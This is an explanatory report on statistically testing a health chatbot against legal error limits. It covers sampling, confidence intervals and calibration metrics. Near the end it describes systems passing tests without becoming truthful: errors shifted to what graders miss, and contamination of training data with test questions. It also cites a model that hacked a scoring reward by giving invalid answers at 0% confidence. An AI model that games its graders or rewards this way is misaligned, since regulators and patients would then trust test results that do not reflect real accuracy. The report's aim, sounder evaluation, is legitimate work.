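Physicians can judge what a wrong answer is likely to do to a patient. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate each possible action using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm, and the specialists mostly gave similar ratings. But deciding that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones is a value judgment that medical expertise can't settle. The regulator should make that judgment openly, after hearing from patients as well as physicians, and before anyone sees the results. The company should not set the weights, because it could choose weights that are low for the errors its own product tends to make. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical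 for general benchmarks, since harm depends on the question, the application and the user. The problem is easier for a single health product, though harm still varies between users. A wrong dose of paracetamol, for example, is more dangerous for a small child than for an adult.

A regulator could avoid most of this by setting two limits on false answers, for example 2% for all material falsehoods and 0.1% for those that could cause severe harm. Someone would still have to define "severe", but nobody would have to decide how many mild errors equal one severe error, and a company could not offset a dangerous answer with accurate answers about colds.

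## How many questions a pass or fail verdict needs

Testers can ask the health assistant only a sample of the questions its limit covers, and the error rate in the sample will usually differ from the rate over all of them. Statisticians call this difference sampling error. If the assistant's true error rate is 2%, a random sample of 1,000 questions produces 20 errors on average, but about one sample in ten contains 14 or fewer, and about one in ten contains 26 or more.

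If the questions are independent and each has the same chance *p* of a false answer, the chance of exactly *d* errors in *n* questions is

*n*! / (*d*! (*n* − *d*)!) × *p*ᵈ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵈ.

The chance that a system passes a test that allows *c* errors is the sum of these chances for every *d* from 0 to *c*, as NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* explains. The figures below use this formula and assume that graders make no mistakes and that the questions are a random sample of the target population.

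### False passes and false fails

The simplest rule passes the assistant if it makes at most 20 errors in 1,000 questions. The testing company TÜV calls this kind of rule "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", and warns that the chance of a wrong verdict can reach 50% when a result is on the limit. Under the 20-error rule, an assistant with a true error rate of 2.5% passes 18% of the time, and one with a true error rate of exactly 2%, which complies, fails 44% of the time.

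A stricter rule requires 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 2%. It sets the maximum number of errors so that an assistant with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass no more than 5% of the time. Such an assistant makes 12 or fewer errors in 3.8% of samples and 13 or fewer in 6.4%, so the maximum is 12. The rule almost never passes an assistant with a 2.5% error rate, but it fails one with a 1% rate, half the legal limit, 21% of the time.

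The table shows the chance of passing under both rules, with 1,000 questions and with 3,000.

| True error rate | 1,000 questions, up to 20 errors | 1,000 questions, up to 12 errors | 3,000 questions, up to 60 errors | 3,000 questions, up to 47 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1.5% | 92% | 27% | 99% | 65% |
| 2% | 56% | 4% | 53% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 18% | 0.3% | 4% | under 0.1% |
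| 3% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With 3,000 questions, the strict rule allows 47 errors, or 1.57%, and an assistant with a true error rate of 1% almost always passes. More questions help much less if the true rate is close to the limit. An assistant with a true rate of 1.5% still fails about a third of the time.

A regulator can calculate how many questions it needs from the risks of a wrong verdict it is willing to accept. It needs about 1,570 questions, and should allow up to 22 errors, if an assistant with a 2% error rate is to pass no more than 5% of the time and one with a 1% error rate is to fail no more than 5% of the time. If an assistant with a 1.5% error rate is also to fail no more than 5% of the time, it needs roughly 7,400. If professional fact-checking costs about $85 per answer, as the prices Niwa and colleagues paid imply, the first test costs about $133,000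 and the second about $630,000.

Tests that compare models can be smaller. Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that, under plausible assumptions, 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of three percentage points between two models 80% of the time. But three points is more than the health assistant's total error allowance.

### Confidence intervals for low error rates

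A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual method extends the range 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate, *r*. The standard error for *n* answers is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). If the assistant makes 18 errors in 1,000 answers, the interval is 1.0% to 2.6%, so the measured 1.8% is not enough to establish that the assistant meets the limit.

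This method works badly for small tests and for rates near zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that when a model makes no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average across models of every level of accuracy, and the method does much worse for very accurate ones. A model with a true error rate of 1% will make no errors on 100 questions 37% of the time, and the interval will then be 0% to 0%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) warns that researchers often use unsuitable intervals when labelled datasets are small or performance is high.

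Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about which rates are plausible and updates it with the results. They find the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial formula, wider than necessary. The extra width is an advantage in a legal test because it keeps the risk of a false pass at or below the stated level. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a binomial test like the strict rule is equivalent to requiring the upper end of a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval to be within the limit. For the assistant, that upper end is 1.94% with 12 errors and 2.06% with 13.

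Strict guarantees can exclude systems that seem to qualify. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model answered almost every question in a science test and got 8.1% of its answers wrong. It qualified for a certificate with a 20% risk limit but not one with a 10% limit, because there was too little data to rule out a true error rate above 10%.

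### When a test finds no errors

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An error-free test gives 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* if this chance is at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* has to be at least about 3/*p*. Equivalently, after *n* questions without an error, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three.

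For the 2% limit, the exact calculation gives 149 questions. A test that short would fail an assistant for a single error, so an assistant with a true error rate of 1% would pass only 22% of the time. A separate limit of 0.1% on severely harmful falsehoods would need at least 2,995 answers with no such falsehood.

Confirming Pieces Technologies' advertised "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 would require about 300,000 outputs without a severe hallucination. At one minute per output, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A single severe hallucination would raise the requirement to about 474,000 outputs. A system whose true rate was exactly 1 per 100,000 would probably fail, because only a much better system is likely to produce so many outputs without a severe hallucination. At a rate of 1 per million, the chance of none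 in 300,000 outputs is 74%.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The correct interval width also depends on whether the result describes benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) shows that the two need different calculations.

Suppose the assistant always gives the same answer to the same question and makes 18 errors on a list of 1,000 questions. Its error rate on that list is exactly 1.8%, with no sampling error, so it passes if a contract allows at most 2% on that list. If the list is a sample of what patients might ask, the error rate across all those possible questions is uncertain, and the interval is again 1.0% to 2.6%.

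Miller's formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error, shows where the two kinds of uncertainty come from. If testers ask each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of the average score is

(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*,

where *B* measures how much a system's chance of being right differs between questions, and *W* measures how inconsistent it is on the same question. Generalized accuracy needs both terms. Benchmark accuracy needs only the second, because the questions are fixed. The usual standard error covers both, so it gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

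Keller and colleagues also use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each language model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the chance *q* of a correct answer follows from

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = ability − difficulty.

The statistical model estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. The researchers applied it to 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower on GPQA-Diamond, for example.

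The method also helps explain a score. According to NIST's summary, chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for them. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on the penguin task when answering the same question again, but their results varied more from question to question. A developer could use this information to decide whether to fix particular weaknesses or make the system more consistent.

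For a pass or fail verdict, the simple count is probably easier to defend than a mixed model, which needs more assumptions. Under a mixed model, a company could object that its result depends partly on its competitors' answers, which help determine each question's estimated difficulty. At an error rate near 2%, most questions would also produce no errors, leaving little evidence of their difficulty.

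### Questions that are not independent

The binomial formula overstates a test's precision if the questions come in related groups. A single misunderstanding about warfarin, a blood thinner, may cause an assistant to get ten questions wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions. The same correction made only a 10% difference on another reading test, so testers have to measure the effect of grouping for each test.

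Suppose the health test has ten questions on each of 100 medicines, and the correlation between errors on the same medicine is 0.2. The variance of the error count grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 1,000 questions give about as much information as 357 independent ones. If testers still allow 12 errors, an assistant with an error rate of exactly 2% passes about 15% of the time instead of 4%. Testers can adjust the pass mark for this, but Bowyer and colleagues show that the usual correction is unreliable when there is little data. Asking one question about each of 1,000 subjects is better where possible.

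#### Repeated runs

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a true answer one time and a false one the next. *evalci* (2026), a paper on evaluation software, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Asking each question several times reduces this noise, but a repeat adds less information than a new question. Suppose 4% of questions produce a false answer half the time and the rest never do, for an overall error rate of 2%. Asking 1,000 questions five times each gives 5,000 answers, but by Miller's formula they are as informative as about 1,690 questions asked once. If the assistant instead always failed on the same 2% of questions and no others, the repeats would add nothing. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) handles repeats by giving each prompt its own term in a mixed model.

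Running each task a few times can still be useful. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends several runs per task, based on a study that ran 14 models as agents five times on each task. Of two systems with the same accuracy, one may fail on the same tasks every time, which its developer can fix or warn about, while the other fails on different tasks from run to run. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a statistical model that used five trials per task closely matched results from 80.

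Miller advises testers not to remove the randomness in a model's answers by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls that randomness. Doing so changes the system under test. In one of Miller's examples, a model with an average accuracy of 67% scores 75% at temperature zero, because it then always gives its most likely answer. If the public uses the assistant at a higher temperature, testers should test it at that temperature.

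#### Small subgroups

If a 1,000-question test includes 100 questions about drug interactions, it cannot show with 95% confidence that the error rate on interactions is below 2%. Even if all 100 answers were correct, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3%. The regulator would need at least 149 interaction questions, and many more if it wanted to allow any errors.

Some specialised benchmarks have far smaller groups. Bowyer and colleagues mention a mathematics test with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems. A score for a category that small is almost worthless as evidence of compliance.

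Separate verdicts also create more chances for a false fail. Suppose the assistant has a true error rate of 1% in each of ten subjects, and the regulator asks 1,000 questions on each and allows 12 errors. The assistant passes each subject 79% of the time but passes all ten only about 10% of the time. A regulator that wants ten verdicts therefore needs to ask more questions on each subject. Alternatively, it could require strict proof only for the most dangerous subjects and report the results for the others without a verdict.

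### Who should bear the uncertainty

Suppose the assistant makes 16 errors in 1,000 answers. This result doesn't show with 95% confidence that its error rate is either below or above 2%. A regulator would need at least 29 errors to prove a violation with the same confidence. Any number from 13 to 28 is inconclusive, so the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* recognises that a test can be inconclusive but gives no rules for what to do next.

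Feng and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer by presuming that a system breaks the limit until the evidence shows otherwise. Manufacturing tests have traditionally been more lenient toward the producer. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a few items from a batch, called a lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes designing such a test around two defect rates, an acceptable quality level at which the lot should usually pass and a higher rate at which it should rarely pass.

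The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tests medical gloves this way, by filling them with water and looking for leaks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 800—General* (2022) sets the sample sizes and the number of defects allowed, and specifies that several holes in one glove count as one defect. For surgeons' gloves, the acceptable quality level is 1.5%. The FDA tests 80 gloves from a lot of 501 to 1,200 and accepts the lot if at most three are defective. By the binomial formula, a lot with 1.5% defects passes 97% of the time, and one with 5% defects passes 43% of the time.

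That leniency is more reasonable for gloves than it would be for the assistant. A manufacturer submits many lots, and if all of them had 5% defects, the FDA would almost certainly reject at least one of the first five it tested. According to the FDA's *Surgeons' Gloves and Patient Examination Gloves; Defects* (2011), the verdict also applies lot by lot, so the manufacturer loses one batch after a false fail. An AI company might face one test a year, with a pass covering millions of answers and a fail taking its whole product off the market.

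If the test result is unclear, the developer should probably not get permission to launch. The developer can pay for more questions or improve the assistant until the result is clear, while patients can do neither. The main objection is cost, since a small company with a good product may be unable to afford several thousand expert-graded answers. Publicly funding the grading would address that objection better than lowering the standard of proof. An unclear result should not lead to a fine, however, because it is hard to justify punishing a company whose product may well comply.

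A regulator could also use fewer questions by testing the assistant in stages, as the FDA does with surgeons' gloves. For lots of more than 35,000 gloves, the FDA examines 125 at a time. It accepts the lot if at most one of the first 125 is defective, rejects it if at least seven are, and otherwise continues, up to a total of 875. The regulator would have to fix the stopping points beforehand, because false passes would become much more common if the company could stop whenever the count looked favourable.

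Retests also need care, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. An assistant at exactly 2% has a 3.8% chance of passing the strict 1,000-question test on a single attempt, but a 32% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts. For comparison, when a company repairs a rejected lot of gloves, an independent laboratory has to test it under a tighter sampling plan.

Whatever balance a regulator chooses, it should publish the chance of passing at each true error rate, which engineers call the operating characteristic curve. A US inspection regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile prints these curves for its own sampling plans. The phrase "Type I error" is best avoided, because it means a false fail in NIST's description of acceptance sampling but a false pass in Feng and colleagues' test.

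### When an update invalidates a result

The Code of Federal Regulations (*7 CFR Part 43*) defines a lot as units made "under essentially the same conditions". The nearest equivalent for an AI system is the frozen configuration in deVadoss's proposal. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) limits its statistical guarantee to one declared combination of model, subject area, computing budget and target error rate. A new model, a rewritten hidden instruction, a different search tool or a changed temperature can each alter the assistant's answers, so the old result no longer establishes its error rate, but a cosmetic change such as a new colour scheme leaves the result valid.

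A newer model may be less reliable than its predecessor. Princeton University researchers found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability, which includes consistency, improved only slightly, so a more accurate model could still be less consistent than the one before it.

A full test after every small change would be very expensive, but a company can compare the old and new versions on the same questions. Suppose both are wrong on the same 8 of 1,000 questions, the old version alone is wrong on 2 more, and the new version alone on 12 more. The totals are 10 and 20 errors, and a comparison that ignored the pairing would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A paired comparison gives stronger evidence by looking at the 14 questions that only one version got wrong. If the versions were equally good,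 the new one would account for 12 or more of those 14 errors less than 1% of the time.

A small comparison can miss a real increase in the error rate, so finding no significant difference does not prove that the update is safe. The company should have to show that any increase is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, and that the old version passed by enough to allow for an increase of that size. Otherwise, the new version needs a full test. Small increases can also accumulate, so the company needs to compare each update with the version that last passed a full test, not just with the previous update.

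## Whether calibration metrics could be legal thresholds

The 2% limit counts a false answer the same whether the health assistant stated it flatly or called it a guess. A rule based on calibration would penalise unjustified confidence instead of every mistake. Such a rule suits duties to acknowledge uncertainty, like the one in the American memorandum M-26-04, and leaves room for useful answers to hard questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, its users know which answers to check.

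### Two ways to score confidence

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers record a confidence level and a grade for each answer, then sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

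Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers fall in a bin with an average confidence of 90%, and 160 of them are right. The bin's accuracy is 80%, which is 10 percentage points below its average confidence. Because the bin holds a fifth of the answers, it adds 2 points to the expected calibration error (ECE).

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability, *c*, and the outcome, *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

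Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)².

Lower is better. Stating 90% costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a system gets the best expected score by stating the true probability that it is right. If that probability is *p* and the system states *c*, its expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

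The system cannot change the last term by stating a different confidence, and the term before it is zero only when *c* equals *p*. If a system has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.21 when it states 70% and 0.30 when it states 100%. Squaring the difference is essential because with the absolute difference, those scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, and the system would do better by exaggerating its confidence.

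Comparing two systems shows a different weakness of ECE. System A states 70% confidence on every question, while System B states 95% on half the questions and 45% on the rest.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 70% | 95% on one half, 45% on the other |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | about 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | about 0.80 |

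Both systems would pass a threshold on ECE alone with a perfect score, but System B's users can rely on half its answers and check the others, while System A's users cannot tell which ones to check. AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. System B's Brier score is 0.1475, the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55.

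The Brier score separates the two systems, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. A perfectly calibrated forecaster of coin tosses scores 0.25, which is worse than System A. A pass mark set on one collection of questions would therefore mean little on another. When errors are rare, the score is also insensitive to confidence and almost the same as the error rate. If the health assistant is right 98% of the time, it scores 0.0196 by always stating 98% confidence and 0.0200 by always claiming certainty.

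Neither ECE nor the Brier score can work as a legal threshold without a minimum accuracy requirement. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a model trained on a toy task with a reward based on the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. The model learned to give an invalid answer to nearly every question and to state 0% confidence in it. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, the best possible value, although its accuracy was zero.

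### Which confidence to measure

Testers can get a model's confidence level from the probabilities it assigns to its own words, a stated percentage, or the hedges in its answer.

A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" is a reasonable measure of confidence in answer B. For a paragraph of medical advice, the token probabilities give only the likelihood of that exact wording, which is tiny even if the model would give the same advice every time. Many companies also withhold these probabilities from outsiders, and users never see them.

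Testers can ask almost any system to state its confidence as a percentage, but the result depends on how they ask. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. Models also round their percentages. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 models, and on one task the chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers. More importantly, the health assistant doesn't normally state percentages, so a tester who asks for them measures something its users don't receive.

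Users do see hedges, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain", but testers have to decide what probability each one expresses. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 responses containing hedges like "maybe" because their plan had no rule for scoring them. A hedge may not express a probability at all. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research showing that people also hedge to be polite, and hedge more often when the consequences are serious, so "You may want to see a doctor" could express doubt or only politeness.

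A model can be well calibrated on one kind of confidence and badly calibrated on another. Michael and colleagues found that stated percentages were slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for the three models they compared. However, the models had often named their answer while reasoning, which inflates the later token probability. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information in models' internal activity about whether an answer was right, but the signal behind their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. A regulator concerned with what users are led to believe should measure the wording users see, even though wording is harder to score than stated percentages or token probabilities.

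### Bins, small samples and hidden groups

The number of bins used to calculate ECE can determine the result. Suppose a system states 91% confidence on half its answers and gets 99% of them right, then states 99% confidence on the other half and gets 91% right. With ten equal bins, all the answers fall in the bin from 90% to 100%. Average confidence and accuracy there are both 95%, so the ECE is zero, a perfect score, even though the system is less accurate when it is more confident. With twenty equal bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 8 percentage points.

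Sampling error tends to raise expected calibration error (ECE), especially when a test has few questions or uses many bins. Random gaps above and below the true accuracy do not cancel out, because ECE ignores their direction. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system states 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% confidence equally often. Chance alone would give it an average ECE of about 2 points in a test of 1,000 questions and about 7 points in a test of 100. A fixed limit of 5 points would therefore fail many well-calibrated systems in a small test.

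*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, mathematically derive an optimal number for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of answers. A regulator could use such results to fix the bins and the sample size in advance, but the legal threshold would then apply only to tests that use those bins and that sample size.

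An average can also hide poor calibration on a subject where errors are dangerous. Suppose the health assistant states 90% confidence in every answer, and is right on 98% of routine questions but only 58% of questions about drug interactions. If a fifth of the questions are about interactions, it is right 90% of the time overall and its ECE is zero, even though it is overconfident by 32 points on interactions.

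Real models show a milder version of this pattern. Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the age at which the person would die and the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. They took the true probabilities from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, models gave a 34% chance on average, while the true figure was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they gave 81%, while the true figure was 92%. Their confidence rose with the wider range, but not enough, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A company could therefore make an overconfident product look well calibrated, or even cautious, by adding easy questions to the test.

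### How well calibrated current models are

The models that Michael and colleagues tested were 88% confident on average across six question sets, but were right 79% of the time. The researchers preregistered the study, but the newest models they tested date from 2025. Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on the age-at-death task, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.7 points, compared with 15 for the others.

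*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between newer models. Fifteen models answered 200 private multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given date. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

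The researchers conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak, because the two leading models' published scores are identical and the Brier score partly measures accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 was also underconfident on all four types of question. An ECE limit would penalize this, although a regulator would probably prefer an overly cautious health product to an overconfident one.

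Models' confidence is much less reliable on very hard questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers 2,500 expert questions and reports a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. In late November 2026, the most accurate model on it answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46.4% and an error of 51 points, while another model with an accuracy of 46.5% had an error of only 20. Contributors had to submit questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which makes overconfidence more likely to appear, so these errors are much larger than one would expect in ordinary use. However, the difference in error between two almost equally accurate models shows that calibration can vary independently of accuracy.

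Even a well-calibrated model may have to discard many correct answers to reduce its error rate. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed earlier studies and found that AUROC on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining uncertain questions, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to discard about 28%. They recommend that researchers stop relying on ECE and publish the whole curve of correct answers lost at each error rate.

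Companies could publish calibration results for their models, but few seem to. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 did include some.

#### What post-training does

Pretraining encourages calibration because it uses a proper scoring rule to score the probability a model gave to the word that came next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this reasoning from individual words to the meaning of whole answers. It also explains that calibration may not survive reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards a model for good responses, because the reward need not depend on stated probabilities.

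*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, only for correct answers to mathematics problems. The model's average confidence on a competition test rose from about 88% to over 98%, and it became overconfident even in its wrong answers.

Developers can reward calibration during training, but the resulting model may look more like System A than System B. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve. The model initially stated high confidence almost every time, so it rarely tried low values and had little chance to learn when they were appropriate. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests than on the easier one, but its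 average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues fixed much of this by first training the model on examples that covered the full range of confidence. Across 16 benchmarks, both calibration and discrimination improved while accuracy stayed about the same. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that earlier methods of improving calibration reduced accuracy, but *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that a new method improved both calibration and accuracy. Developers could therefore probably meet a legal calibration requirement, at least on questions with checkable answers. There is much less evidence that they could do so for long medical answers.

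### How people read hedges

A calibrated answer protects users only if they notice the uncertainty it expresses. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants answers and explanations from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of participants, who saw only the models' usual explanations, had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

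Participants were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am sure". When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. But their own answers did not become more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful mainly to someone who can look for a better one. The participants could not do this, but a patient can call a pharmacist.

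The effect depends on hedging the right statements. In a user study in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers knew which of an AI partner's statements were wrong and added hedges only to those. People's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. When the hedges were based on the system's own uncertainty, they appeared on 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones, and the researchers found no significant effect on acceptance. The study was small, so it does not rule out a useful effect. But even with perfectly placed hedges, people still accepted about a third of the wrong statements, which would be far too many if the statements were about doses.

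*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A calibration test that used only calm, neutral questions would miss this.

### Where a calibration rule could work

A legal threshold would work best for products that give a numerical probability for something testers can later check, such as whether a mole is a melanoma. A regulator could compare the product's Brier score with the score from stating the overall frequency every time. In the two-system example, this constant forecast scores 0.21. System A does no better, while System B's score is 30% lower. Requiring an improvement of at least 20% would fail A and pass B, and would partly adjust for the difficulty of the questions. The rule would still need a fixed set of questions, a minimum accuracy and separate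 results for important groups of patients. ECE could be included in the report but should not be the pass mark.

The health assistant gives no probabilities, so a simpler rule would suit it better. The rule would allow materially false statements in at most 2% of the answers it gives without a clear warning of uncertainty. This checks a single bin, and only for overconfidence. Suppose the assistant gives 850 unqualified answers, 9 of them false, and 150 hedged answers, 30 of them false. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, which fails the original limit. But only 1.1% of its unqualified answers are false, low enough to pass with 95% confidence, and the 20% error rate among the hedged answers shows that it hedged roughly where it was more likely to be wrong.

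Hedged answers would need a cap, as would needless refusals. Yona and colleagues point out that uniform hedging gives users no information about any particular answer. For the same reason, a standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" should not count as a warning. Regulators could test the wording of hedges by showing sample answers to ordinary readers and asking how far they would trust them, which would be fairer than using a list of approved phrases. Severely harmful falsehoods should count against the assistant even if it hedged them, since many people will act on a hedged answer.

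A single calibration threshold would be hard to justify for general-purpose chatbots because, like a single error rate across all subjects, it could hide poor results in some of them. Regulators could reasonably require developers to publish results by subject, along with the difficulty of the questions and how they measured confidence. A buyer could then see, for example, that a chatbot is well calibrated on geography but badly overconfident about medicines.

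## How developers can pass a test without becoming more truthful

A legal standard can require an AI system to be truthful, but graders testing the system can only reward answers they believe. Critics of the standards that Evans and colleagues propose call this believability "credibility". They argue that developers can most easily meet a truthfulness standard by optimising for credibility, which can make a system less truthful.

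Suppose the health assistant's grader catches 90% of wrong doses but only 30% of misread laboratory results. The assistant gives a wrong dose in 1.5% of its answers and misreads a result in another 1%. Its true error rate is 2.5%, but the grader reports 1.65% if it raises no false alarms. If the developer tries many changes and keeps the ones that lower the reported rate, it could easily end up with a version that gives wrong doses in 0.5% of answers and misreads results in 2.5%. The reported rate would fall to 1.2%, while the true rate would rise to 3%.

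Harm can also shift to forms the test doesn't measure. A system that makes money by misleading people might switch from plain falsehoods to selective truths. A certificate could make this worse, because people tend to check a product less once they trust it.

For these reasons, a pass shouldn't be treated as proof of truthfulness, but a regulator can measure and narrow the gap with a second measurement that the developer has not optimised for. In the example, physicians who read 2,000 random answers would find about 60 false ones, or 3%, which would show the regulator that the grader's 1.2% was far too low. The method fails if the physicians share a misconception, as American paediatricians once did about peanut allergy.

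### Training on the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the web and people post benchmark questions there. If the health assistant has a true error rate of 3% but has memorised the answers to 700 of 1,000 test questions, it should make about nine errors on the other 300. Under the strict rule, which allows 12 errors, it would pass about 88% of the time, but it would almost never pass on 1,000 new questions.

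Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on questions that only resemble those on the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when trained with 70% Arena data, but it improved little on other tasks. The Arena measures user preference rather than truthfulness, but a developer could tune a model to a known truthfulness test in the same way.

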